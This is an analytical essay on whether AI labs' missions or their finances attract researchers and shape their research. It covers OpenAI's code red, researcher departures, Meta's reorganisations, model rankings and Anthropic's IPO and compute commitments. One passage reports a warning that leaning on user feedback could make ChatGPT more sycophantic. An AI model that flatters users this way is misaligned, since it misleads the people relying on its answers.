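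Colleagues probably also influence where researchers work, which makes every other explanation harder to test. If one admired researcher moves for the money and five friends follow, the data will show six people moving to the same lab, even though only one moved for the pay. From the start, Anthropic had an advantage in recruiting through personal ties, because its founders had worked together at OpenAI and many of its early recruits knew them.

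### Openness as a recruiting tool

OpenAI's leaders understood early that ideals help with hiring. In January 2016, weeks after the company's launch, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He argued that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, for recruitment purposes. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in 2024 to show that Musk had agreed that the company should become less open over time.

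Many of the people OpenAI wanted came from universities or from corporate labs that published freely. They valued openness, as did the life scientists who wanted extra pay to give up publishing. Sutskever's email shows that at least one founder saw this appeal to recruits as a reason to be open, though he already expected the policy to end, so researchers who joined for the openness were relying on a policy that was less permanent than it looked.

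The email is weaker evidence about the mission itself, because Sutskever treated broad benefit as the lasting commitment and openness as a temporary way of serving it. He could have believed in both. But candidates could not tell which ideals OpenAI's leaders considered permanent, so the email is a good reason to be sceptical of what labs tell recruits.

DeepMind may have lost researchers by becoming less open. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had introduced stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI. At about the same time, its hiring fell relative to its departures, and Zeki's researchers think the new rules may have contributed. But Anthropic and OpenAI were gaining people even though they also keep their most valuable methods secret. Secrecy probably did more harm at DeepMind because its staff had joined expecting openness.

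### What Anthropic's listing could reveal

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held a total of $232 billion in equity (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million each, though early employees presumably own far more than recent hires.

*‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. This would have been worth more than $4 million for an average employee, but a lock-up agreement prevents them from selling the rest immediately. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) lists later dates when holders of other restricted shares may be able to sell, the last being 76 days after the prospectus. By MarketWatch's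 count, about 1.3 billion shares become available in four steps between 15 December and 2 February, and another 1.7 billion soon after Anthropic publishes its annual results.

On the day Anthropic listed, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether staff would now leave. The lock-up alone gives them no reason to stay, because it also covers former employees. Someone with vested shares can resign now and sell them when the lock-up ends. The financial reward for staying comes from unvested shares, so if money has been keeping people at Anthropic, those with little left to vest should leave first.

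Even if many researchers left, that would not prove they had never cared about the mission. A person with $44 million can retire, start a company or work unpaid on AI safety, and might reasonably think the safety work would do more good than staying. Where people go will therefore matter. Staying will also become more informative, because someone who is already rich and has few shares left to vest must be getting something besides money from the job. That could be the mission, colleagues, status or the pleasure of the research.

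New recruits may be a better test of whether the mission attracts researchers than existing staff, because Anthropic can no longer offer shares in a $170 billion company that might be worth a trillion. For its value to rise sevenfold again, it would have to exceed $8 trillion. If Anthropic keeps recruiting researchers despite higher offers from Meta when its shares look like an ordinary investment, the mission will be a more convincing explanation.

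In early December it was still too soon to tell. Staff had been able to sell only their first-day allowance, and outsiders could not see how much of it they had sold. Selling would not show disloyalty, because anyone with most of their wealth in one company has good reason to diversify.

### Data that would separate mission from money

The most useful data would be competing offers to the same researcher, as in Stern's study of biologists. The data would include the pay, shares, compute and freedom to publish in each offer, and the researcher's choice. With enough cases, an economist could find the pay gap at which half the researchers accept the lower-paid offer.

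Suppose half of researchers choose Anthropic over Meta when Meta pays $3 million a year more. A typical researcher would then value everything else about Anthropic, compared with Meta, at $3 million a year. If the same comparison between OpenAI and Meta gave $1 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI offered similar compute, colleagues and prospects, the $2 million difference would be a reasonable estimate of how much more researchers value Anthropic's mission than OpenAI's.

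Comparing vesting schedules would help show whether current employees stay for their shares. Two colleagues who do the same work may have very different amounts still to vest, perhaps because one joined when the shares were much cheaper. If both are equally likely to stay, the shares are probably not what keeps them.

Changes in a company's mission could also help show whether the mission keeps researchers, because pay and compute often stay the same for a while afterwards. OpenAI, for example, published new principles in April 2026. If people who joined under the old Charter have since left at a higher rate than newer colleagues with similar pay and experience, the old mission probably mattered to them.

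A fall in the share price is the opposite test, because it reduces the value of employees' shares without changing the mission. Anthropic's staff may already have faced a mild version. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed a fifth lower on the second, while most of the staff's holdings were still locked up.

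## Does a shared goal direct research better?

If a shared goal helps a lab decide what its researchers work on, staff should be able to settle disputes by asking what serves that goal, and managers should be able to protect research that will take years to produce results. The most informative cases are ones where a company had to give something up, because a lab with chips to spare can approve almost every request.

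### OpenAI's bet on language models

OpenAI was still pursuing several lines of research in 2019. Its software beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 that April, and in October it demonstrated a robot hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. It was also training larger and larger language models. In January 2020 its researchers published evidence that a language model's errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve as the model, its training data and the computing power used to train it grow. GPT-3, which followed within months, was over a hundred times the size of GPT-2. By 2021 OpenAI had closed its robotics team.

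Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led that team, explained the closure in terms of AGI. He still believed in the team's approach, but thought that training on large amounts of existing data was a much cheaper way to make models more intelligent. This is a good example of a goal determining how resources are used, since a company that wanted to sell robots would have continued the work.

But the goal had not ruled out robots in 2016, when OpenAI planned to build one. The evidence about scaling had changed since then. Before paying for a language model ten times larger, managers could now estimate how much better it would be, and nobody had a comparable forecast for robot hands. People who accepted the forecast could agree quickly on what to do, as the theory of shared beliefs would predict.

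Google's researchers had built a working chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021 without an AGI mission. According to *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026), Noam Shazeer, who helped build it, left in frustration because Google was slow to turn it into a product.

### The code red of December 2025

On 1 December 2025, Sam Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red" and calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Two weeks earlier, Google had released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's best models on several benchmarks. OpenAI postponed advertising, agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse, according to PPC Land. Altman also told teams to pause side projects, including the video generator Sora, for eight weeks, according to AIChief's *Sam Altman pauses OpenAI projects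 to strengthen ChatGPT* (2025), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

OpenAI's executives presented the code red as routine. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, called it "a way of forcing company focus" at an event covered by Fortune (2025). In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said OpenAI had declared code reds before. If people could reliably tell from a shared goal which projects to drop, OpenAI would not need to declare an emergency to make them do it.

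OpenAI delayed advertising, among other things, during the code red, so it was not simply choosing revenue over research. Altman was protecting the product whose users he feared losing. His method was also typical of a product company. He wanted "better use of user signals", meaning more reliance on how users react to answers, according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Futurism warned that this could make the models more sycophantic.

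### The researchers who lost the argument

OpenAI's researchers have to apply to senior executives for computing "credits". *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times investigation republished by The Irish Times, drew on ten current and former employees. People close to the company said that executives had often refused requests from researchers who did not work on language models, or had given them too little compute to test their ideas. The teams behind Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected. Some of this began well before the code red, since OpenAI had been winding down other projects over the previous year.

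Jerry Tworek's departure from OpenAI in January 2026 is the clearest case of a researcher leaving over the shift. He had joined in 2019, when the company had around 30 employees, and led its work on reasoning models. He wanted to study continuous learning, which would let a model keep learning from new data without forgetting what it already knew. According to people close to him, OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for more compute and staff, and the dispute ended in a stand-off with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. Pachocki reportedly thought the existing design of language models was more promising than Tworek's approach.

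Both men wanted AGI. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, Tworek calls continuous learning one of the last building blocks needed for AGI, which he expects by 2029. Their shared goal could not settle a disagreement about how to reach it, so Pachocki decided because he was more senior. He may well have been right, since a lab with limited chips has to turn down some good researchers. But Tworek left rather than accept the decision, even though he shared the goal.

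Tworek blames commercial pressure, saying that risky fundamental research is no longer possible at a company that prioritises measures such as user growth. Chen rejects this, and told the Financial Times that long-term research still received most of OpenAI's compute and investment, through hundreds of projects that researchers proposed themselves. Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), an interview with Chen, describes him as helping to rank about 300 projects in a lab of 500 people.

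Tworek and Chen could both be right. A five-year project to build better language models would count towards Chen's majority, but would not help someone who thinks language models need replacing. Outsiders would need to know how much compute goes to ideas that compete with OpenAI's main approach, and Chen's answer does not cover that.

The Financial Times linked two other departures to the change in strategy, but they are weaker evidence about long-term research. Andrea Vallone, who led research on model policy, joined Anthropic after being assigned to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT, a task two people called "impossible". Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in 2025 and suggested that OpenAI preferred research that promoted the company.

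Tworek also thinks very high pay makes researchers cautious, because people with a lot to lose avoid projects that might fail and look for quick results instead. If he is right, a lab that raises pay to keep its researchers may discourage the risky long-term research that its mission is supposed to protect.

### From chatbots to business software

OpenAI changed direction again within four months. In March 2026 Fidji Simo, its head of applications, told staff to pause all "side quests" and concentrate on coding and business users, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). On 24 March the company said it would close Sora, and Disney dropped a plan to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. OpenAI also retreated from handling purchases inside ChatGPT. Altman had postponed work on agents in December, along with other projects, but in February OpenAI hired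 the creator of OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, and by March agents were central to its plans.

Competition from Anthropic seems to have prompted the change at OpenAI. CTech's *Code red* cites a Wall Street Journal report in which senior OpenAI officials said "doing everything all at once" had put the company on the defensive. Anthropic had concentrated on coding tools and was winning business customers with them.

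OpenAI launched the Sora video app in September 2025, despite its 2023 rule against projects that do not contribute to AGI. Newport, in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, asked why a company that expected its technology to transform the economy soon would release a video app. Closing Sora six months later arguably brought OpenAI closer to its mission, but compute and money explain the decision at least as well as the mission does. Axios noted that Sora was unprofitable, used a lot of compute and created legal risks shortly before a possible stock-market listing.

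OpenAI also changed how it described its work. It said the Sora research team would continue with "world simulation", which it hopes will advance robotics. TechFinitive's *So long, Sora* reports that Simo's title changed from head of applications to "AGI Deployment". Both descriptions are defensible, since a model that predicts video has to represent how objects move, and OpenAI's mission includes bringing AGI to people. But the new title could apply equally well to a job selling advertisements, so it doesn't show that the mission directed Simo's work.

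By August eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* was describing another reset, and Business Insider had counted 14 executive departures that year. OpenAI is the strongest example of products diverting a mission-led lab from its goal. It has kept to one research bet, on large language models, throughout, but that bet also suits ChatGPT, so this consistency does not show that the mission would have protected research with no product attached.

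### Google combines its laboratories

Google had its own code red after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Goldman (2025) recalls that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that ChatGPT could threaten the future of Search. In April 2023 Pichai merged Google Brain, the research group where the transformer originated, with DeepMind, and put Demis Hassabis in charge. The two laboratories had been developing large models separately, and the merged group built Gemini.

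Kahn describes a sense that basic science is a lower priority at the merged laboratory, Google DeepMind, than it was just before ChatGPT's release. Many of the laboratory's researchers still apply AI to scientific problems, though, and they recently built a system to assist scientists in many fields.

Judged by the models it produced, the merger worked. By November 2025, Gemini 3 was good enough to cause OpenAI's code red. Google, while defending an advertising business, had organised frontier research well enough to overtake OpenAI, the best-known AGI lab. Tworek thinks Google made many of the right decisions, though he mostly blames OpenAI for wasting its lead.

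The judgement had reversed by June 2026. After Shazeer left for OpenAI and John Jumper for Anthropic, shares in Google's parent company fell by more than 5% in a day. Kahn reported that Google no longer held the top places on leaderboards and was releasing models more slowly than OpenAI and Anthropic.

TMTPost's *三天内连失两位传奇*, a Chinese commentary on the departures, blames a conflict between Google's business and its AI mission. Nearly 80% of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising, and the commentary argues that Gemini's real task is therefore to defend Google's share of that market. But Google had the same business when it released Gemini 3 seven months earlier. Shazeer's history doesn't fit this explanation well either. He first left when Google would not release his chatbot, whereas some DeepMind researchers complained that Google had become too interested in products.

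The doubts about Google now look exaggerated. In mid-November 2026, its Gemini 4 Carbon ranked third on a widely used index of model ability, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

AlphaFold is the best example of a product-led company backing long-term research. DeepMind chose the problem, so its mission was partly responsible, but Alphabet paid for years of work on proteins that did not improve Search. Alphabet was most patient with research when no rival threatened its main business. OpenAI also reduced support for exploratory work when it saw rivals as a threat, which suggests that competition affects research at least as much as a company's purpose does.

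### Meta rebuilds its research

Facebook, now Meta, founded FAIR in 2013 as a laboratory that would publish its work openly. The company kept this up for more than a decade, although much of the lab's research had no obvious connection to advertising. FAIR lost its central position after Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed people in April 2025.

Meta reorganised its AI staff three times between May and August 2025. In May Chris Cox, the chief product officer, divided them between a products team and an "AGI Foundations" unit, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). At the end of June Mark Zuckerberg put products and FAIR into Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang. In August Wang split the lab into four groups, including FAIR and a small team he led himself to train the largest models. Meta cut hundreds of jobs in October and moved the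 executive who had led its metaverse work to AI products.

Meta also shifted authority over its AI work. *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave*, a 2025 Financial Times report, noted that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and FAIR's best-known figure, now reported to Wang. Cox lost his oversight of generative AI, and LeCun has since left to found a start-up. Meta's openness also became less certain. By December it was planning a model that customers would pay to use and that it might keep closed, according to Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025).

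Wang and the product executives soon disagreed about what the new model was for. Slashdot's *Meta's New AI Superstars Are Chafing Against the Rest of the Company* (2025), summarising a New York Times report, says Cox and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, wanted Wang's team to train the model on Instagram and Facebook data to improve feeds and advertising. Wang argued that Meta should catch up with its rivals' models before thinking about products. The report also said executives had asked Bosworth to take $2 billion from the budget of Reality Labs, Meta's virtual-reality division, to pay for Wang's team. Meta disputes this.

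Appealing to Meta's purpose would not have settled the argument, because Cox and Bosworth could say that better feeds would help billions of users, and Wang could say that "personal superintelligence" would help them more. Zuckerberg could decide it because he controls the company and Wang reports directly to him. He backed investing heavily in the new models and, in a podcast covered in *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026), loosely put the amount at $100 billion or $200 billion. Wang recalled that Susan Li, the chief financial officer, repeatedly took him aside to warn that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

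Wang's team released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. A personal agent called Muse followed in September, and people downloaded it more than 2.5 million times in about two weeks. By then an updated Muse Spark was roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on tests of coding agents, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In October Meta introduced Muse Wonder, the first of the lab's models it called frontier-class. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) credits a "ground-up overhaul" that began fourteen months earlier.

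The agent's development shows how concrete Meta's aims had become. Wang said in an interview translated in Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026) that a team built a prototype within two weeks and then spent seven months making it reliable. The team listed more than a hundred things the agent should be able to do, then tested and trained it on each. These targets resemble the intermediate goals that Carton found at NASA, and they came from work on a consumer product.

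Meta's rebuilding shows that a product-first company can temporarily put research ahead of its existing products and spend heavily on it, though Zuckerberg expected a competitive model within months. FAIR is a better test of Meta's patience, and Meta lowered FAIR's standing after one disappointing set of models.

### Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek

Alibaba, a Chinese shopping and cloud-computing company that makes the Qwen models, is a useful contrast with DeepSeek because it has a large business to serve. Qwen's technical lead, Lin Junyang, left in March 2026.

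Alibaba kept developing Qwen after the change of leadership, and by 8 November it had confirmed that it was training Qwen 4, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 Tops AI Index With Score of 58* (Blake, 2026). The model uses only 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each token (a word or part of a word). This makes a large model much cheaper to run, which is useful to a company that sells cloud computing. DeepSeek uses the same kind of design. The two companies have different purposes, but both are short of advanced chips, and the shortage predicts their choice of design better than their purposes do.

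Alibaba had not published any test results for Qwen 4, so it is too early to judge how the change of leadership affected its research. DeepSeek's record does not clearly show that a narrow goal works better either. In late October 2026 its best model scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as GLM-5.3 from another Chinese developer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from a third Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, scored 46.

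### Who changed course, and when

It is unclear whether labs with an AGI goal have changed course less often than other labs. OpenAI changed its priorities in December 2025 and again in March 2026. Meta reorganised more often in 2025 than OpenAI did, but a reorganisation does not always change the research. Google made one very large change in 2023 and has since continued to develop Gemini.

Nearly all of these changes followed a rival's success. Google reacted to ChatGPT, Meta to the poor reception of Llama 4, and OpenAI first to Gemini 3 and then to Anthropic's coding tools. A lab that is ahead can easily keep to its plan, so a long period without changes may only mean that the plan is working.

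Anthropic looks the steadiest of the large labs. Tworek praised its focus and said it had achieved remarkable results in coding with less compute and a smaller team than its competitors. But coding models are useful to both its customers and its own researchers, so Anthropic has seldom had to choose between the two groups in public. Its mission will be tested more if the most promising research no longer leads to products that businesses want to buy.

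Mission-driven labs can more easily explain changes of direction. OpenAI could describe launching a video app as a way to bring AI to the public, and closing it as a return to serious work. Meta could say similar things about personal superintelligence, but its investors tend to interpret them in terms of advertising. Analysts told Fortune (2025) that superintelligent models, if Meta built any, would only be a means to better products and more ads.

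A goal is more convincing when a company uses it to say in advance what it will refuse to do. DeepSeek did this, whereas OpenAI interpreted its "out of scope" rule loosely enough to allow a social video app.

### Model standing in late 2026

Mission-driven labs made the best models in the autumn of 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one index. The table uses its results from 27 October (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

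| Company | Place on the scale | Score of its best model | Tests led, out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mission-driven, with a large business | 58 | 4 |
| OpenAI | Mission-driven, with products inside the mission | 57 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | Mission-driven | 32 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | Middle | 50 | 1 |
| Meta | Product-first | No higher than 50 | 1 |

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the remaining test. Google's and Meta's wins were both in the office-work category. Product-minded companies may therefore be relatively good at tasks customers pay for, but two tests are far too few to establish this.

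The scores changed within three weeks. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 first on 17 November, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second at about 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. Google had narrowed its gap with OpenAI from seven points in October to about two. Someone making the same comparison a year earlier, just after Google released Gemini 3, might have concluded that a research lab works best inside an advertising company.

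The choice of tests matters too. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model, one whose developer lets anyone download it, grew from 3 points to 12. The gap grew because the new tests included more of what open-weight models were bad at. Artificial Analysis counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weight model, although Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The best models that people could already download were 26 points behind the leader.

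Even a stable ranking would prove little with so few companies. If the five large American developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI) were ranked at random, the two most mission-driven would take the top two places one time in ten, since there are ten possible pairs. Adding DeepSeek would also weaken the link between mission and rank, because it has a narrower AGI goal than OpenAI but much weaker models.

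DeepSeek also had far less money than Meta or OpenAI. Its 2026 funding round came to roughly $7 billion, while Meta expects capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion that year and OpenAI reportedly plans to spend about $750 billion on compute through 2030. If DeepSeek had OpenAI's chips, its results might suggest that a narrow goal is the best way to run a lab, or that refusing to improve products is an expensive mistake.

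Money alone does not explain how well a lab's models perform, because Meta has spent enormous sums and its models still trailed Anthropic's. But Meta's spending also supports Instagram and Facebook, and its lab had been rebuilding for little more than a year. Comparing Meta before and after the overhaul does not isolate the effect of its new goal, superintelligence, because within a few months Zuckerberg also changed the lab's leader, its researchers, their pay and their compute. Any of these changes could have produced better models without the new goal.

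## Is revenue a by-product of the research?

The labs with the best models in late 2026 also earned a great deal of money from them. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from about $1.2 billion a year earlier. If Anthropic and OpenAI are mission-driven, their revenue should be a by-product of their research, whereas Cohere does research to have something to sell.

Calling revenue a by-product of the research can mean that it results from research aimed at something else, that the people doing the research want something other than the money, or that the company would pursue the same research if the money came from elsewhere. The third meaning matters most for telling a mission-driven lab from a product-first company, because it is the only one about what the company does.

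Revenue can begin as a by-product of research and still influence what is researched next. Suppose a university laboratory that studies yeast discovers a profitable drug by accident. The scientists may care only about yeast. But if the laboratory uses the royalties to hire twenty more people, it will need another drug before the patent expires to keep paying them, and somebody will start asking which experiments might lead to one.

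### OpenAI's two accounts of its revenue

In 2023 Altman told the Financial Times that ChatGPT, the GPT store and OpenAI's service for developers were not really its products but "channels into our one single product, which is intelligence", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's big goal is "magic intelligence in the sky"*. In the article's reading, he meant that selling AI was a means of reaching AGI. Altman made this claim about motive in an interview in which he also said he hoped for more money from Microsoft.

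OpenAI's chief financial officer gave a different account in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, January 2026). She described a cycle in which compute leads to better research, research to better products, and products to more users and revenue, which pays for more compute. She also wrote that "no one predicted" the scale on which people adopted ChatGPT, which is good evidence that OpenAI's revenue began as a by-product. But in Friar's cycle each round of research depends on revenue from the last, so revenue is no longer just a by-product.

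Friar supported her account with three years of figures. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of compute in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025 (a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large power station). Its annualised revenue in those years was $2 billion, $6 billion and more than $20 billion, or about $10 billion per gigawatt each year. Friar believes that more compute would have brought in more revenue sooner. She may be right, but the figures would look much the same if OpenAI had bought more compute whenever it earned more.

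She also wrote that OpenAI commits capital "in tranches against real demand signals", meaning that it pays for compute in stages as it sees evidence that customers want it. This is a sensible way to avoid bankruptcy, but it means customer demand helps determine how much compute OpenAI's researchers will have.

### The cycle as a budget

A lab's spending in any year has to equal the money it receives plus whatever it takes out of savings:

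*research compute + customer compute + other costs = revenue + outside money + savings spent*

Outside money is whatever investors and lenders provide that year. Moving the terms around shows what is left for research:

*research compute = (revenue − customer compute) + outside money + savings spent − other costs*

These equations hold for every lab, whatever its mission, but labs differ in which terms can change. In its early years, OpenAI could spend only what donors gave it. A lab like that can decide on its research after it knows its income, and any revenue it earns is a bonus.

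Revenue becomes a constraint when the lab promises to buy compute years ahead. Most of its spending is then fixed, and revenue has to cover whatever investors and savings do not:

*revenue needed = committed compute + other costs − outside money − savings spent*

Suppose a lab with no savings has committed to spending $50 billion on compute next year and has $10 billion of other costs. If investors will provide $60 billion, it needs no revenue. If they will provide only $20 billion, it needs $40 billion from customers. Its managers may want AGI just as much in the second case, but they have a reason to prefer research that will help them sell something within the year.

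### Anthropic's customers replace its investors

Anthropic's accounts show how quickly this change can happen. In the first quarter of 2025 it spent about $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue, so investors were paying for most of its research. Parekh (2026), writing in *AI*, calculated from the prospectus that this had fallen to 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026.

Anthropic's spending on compute for research is less clear. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives $2.4 billion for serving customers in the first half of 2026 and a further $9.7 billion for research and development. But the $9.7 billion is probably the total for both, which would leave about $7.3 billion for research and other internal uses. If the two figures were separate, Anthropic would have spent $12.1 billion on compute in the half-year. Forlini (2026), in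 *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts the second quarter at $5.6 billion, so the first quarter would have been $6.5 billion, which is more than Anthropic's total operating costs for that quarter of about $6.4 billion.

| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2.4 |
| Compute for research and other uses | 7.3 (estimate) |
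| All other operating costs | 7.3 (estimate) |
| Operating loss | 0.7 |

Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. On these figures, customers paid for nearly all of its research. Most of its reported net loss of about $81 billion came from an accounting rule. Anthropic had borrowed through notes that convert into shares, and it had to record a loss when those shares rose in value.

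Anthropic earned nearly $7 for every dollar it spent on serving customers, yet it used about three times as much compute for research and other purposes as for serving them. If customers wanted more than it could supply, it could have raised its revenue that month by moving chips from research to serving customers. That looks like evidence that revenue has little influence on how it allocates compute.

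But a company that cared only about money might have made the same choice. Anthropic reported that model versions less than six months old brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue. Customers might have moved to those versions even if they weren't much better, so the figure doesn't mean that 80% of sales would disappear if research stopped. Still, a lab that sold last year's model while its rivals released better ones would probably lose customers quickly.

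Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, after rising by 144% in the quarter before, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Mowshowitz attributes part of the slowdown to Anthropic's models, since people disliked several versions of Claude Opus while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions claims that businesses use less AI in the summer. If he is right about the models, disappointing research can slow Anthropic's growth within months, which gives its managers a strong commercial reason to care about the next model.

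Anthropic had told investors to expect third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, and its November amendment to the prospectus put the final figure at just under $17.0 billion. It still had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations and $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute ordered years in advance (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

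### Reconciling the totals for compute

Short-term compute is expensive, so Anthropic has good reason to sign long contracts, and it has signed many. Journalists who read the October prospectus reported different totals because they counted different contracts. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, gave $417 billion, while Parekh and Mowshowitz gave about $800 billion.

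| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Future leases of compute and infrastructure | Hoffman and colleagues |
| $542–567 billion | The $417 billion plus capacity due to start between 2028 and 2031 | Forlini |
| Up to $750 billion | At least $475 billion of cloud services, plus leased chips | Kahn |
| About $800 billion | The deals with each supplier, added together | Parekh |
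| $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September | Rijo |

The $895.4 billion figure from the November amendment is the best one to use, because Anthropic calculated it and it includes the newest contracts. Some of the increase since October is real. For example, the commitment to Google's cloud service rose from $114.5 billion to about $121.3 billion in a week.

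This total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements that do not yet have a fixed price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). With those included, Anthropic plans to spend more than $1 trillion.

But about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion belongs to arrangements that Anthropic or a supplier may be able to end, or that depend on conditions not yet met. The SpaceX deal is worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but Fried (2026) points out in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice. Without the full $213.8 billion, Anthropic would still owe about $682 billion.

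### How much revenue the commitments require

Anthropic's annualised revenue is $67.8 billion, four times its third-quarter revenue. The $895.4 billion is about 13 times that, but the payments continue until 2045, so it is less misleading to compare revenue with what Anthropic owes in each period.

| Period | Committed spending | Average per year | Compared with annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
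| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion | 1.0 times |
| October 2026 to December 2030 | $447.5 billion | $105 billion | 1.6 times |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $448 billion | $30 billion | 0.4 times |

At its current rate of sales, Anthropic would spend all its revenue over the next year on these commitments, leaving nothing for salaries. To keep compute at 48 cents per dollar of revenue, it would need to average about $219 billion in annual revenue through 2030, more than three times its current rate. Its quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year, which makes that target less daunting, though Anthropic expects its growth to slow.

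Anthropic does not need customers to cover all of this at once. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and then raised $81.3 billion by going public. Nearly all of the money raised should have gone to the company, because Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists existing shareholders as selling only about 3% of the shares on offer. *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) reports that investors were willing to pay $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78. Even with no revenue, the $146.6 billion and the $81.3 billion together would pay for about two years of compute at the average rate through 2030, if Anthropic had no other costs.

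Kahn reports that Anthropic told investors it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign longer contracts with minimum payments, but in June 2026 it had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. So far its customers have shown little sign of leaving, and those who were already buying a year ago now spend about nine times as much.

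If customers suddenly left Anthropic, its researchers might have more compute than ever for a few months. Some of the company's contracts require it to pay for compute whether or not it uses it, so the chips that had been serving customers would become available for research. But the company would also be running out of money to pay for those chips.

Revenue already influences how Anthropic uses compute. Forlini reports that the company is focused on earning more revenue per dollar of compute. A long research project with no product lowers that ratio until it leads to something customers will buy. Managers can accept a lower ratio for a while, as Anthropic did in 2025, but this is harder when the company has a large bill to pay every year and must answer to public shareholders.

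Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors can put the mission ahead of profit in a particular case, but they must weigh the financial cost.

One such decision is how to treat customers who break the rules. According to Fried, customers who violated Anthropic's policies or terms of service provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some outside experts think many of them were using Claude's answers to train competing models. Removing them would cost Anthropic a lot of money now but might protect its business later, so even strict enforcement would not prove that the mission had overridden revenue. Tolerating them would be more revealing, because it would suggest that Anthropic needed the money.

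### Closing the loop as a business plan

Anthropic's growth plan is unusually close to its research goal, because it sells coding tools that its own staff use to build the next model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how this work has changed. Between 2023 and 2025, staff copied short pieces of code from a chatbot. Agents then began to edit whole files, and now they run code and pass hours of work to other agents. The last stage would be closing the loop, when agents could build and train new models by themselves.

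Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average between 2021 and 2025. Fortune (2026) added that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's software.

A lab that produces eight times as much code may speed up its research by much less. Suppose half the time in a research project goes into writing code and half into choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting them. If AI makes the coding eight times faster and changes nothing else, the project takes about 56% as long, so research becomes only about 1.8 times as fast. To gain much more, Anthropic would also need Claude to choose good experiments, and enough chips to run them.

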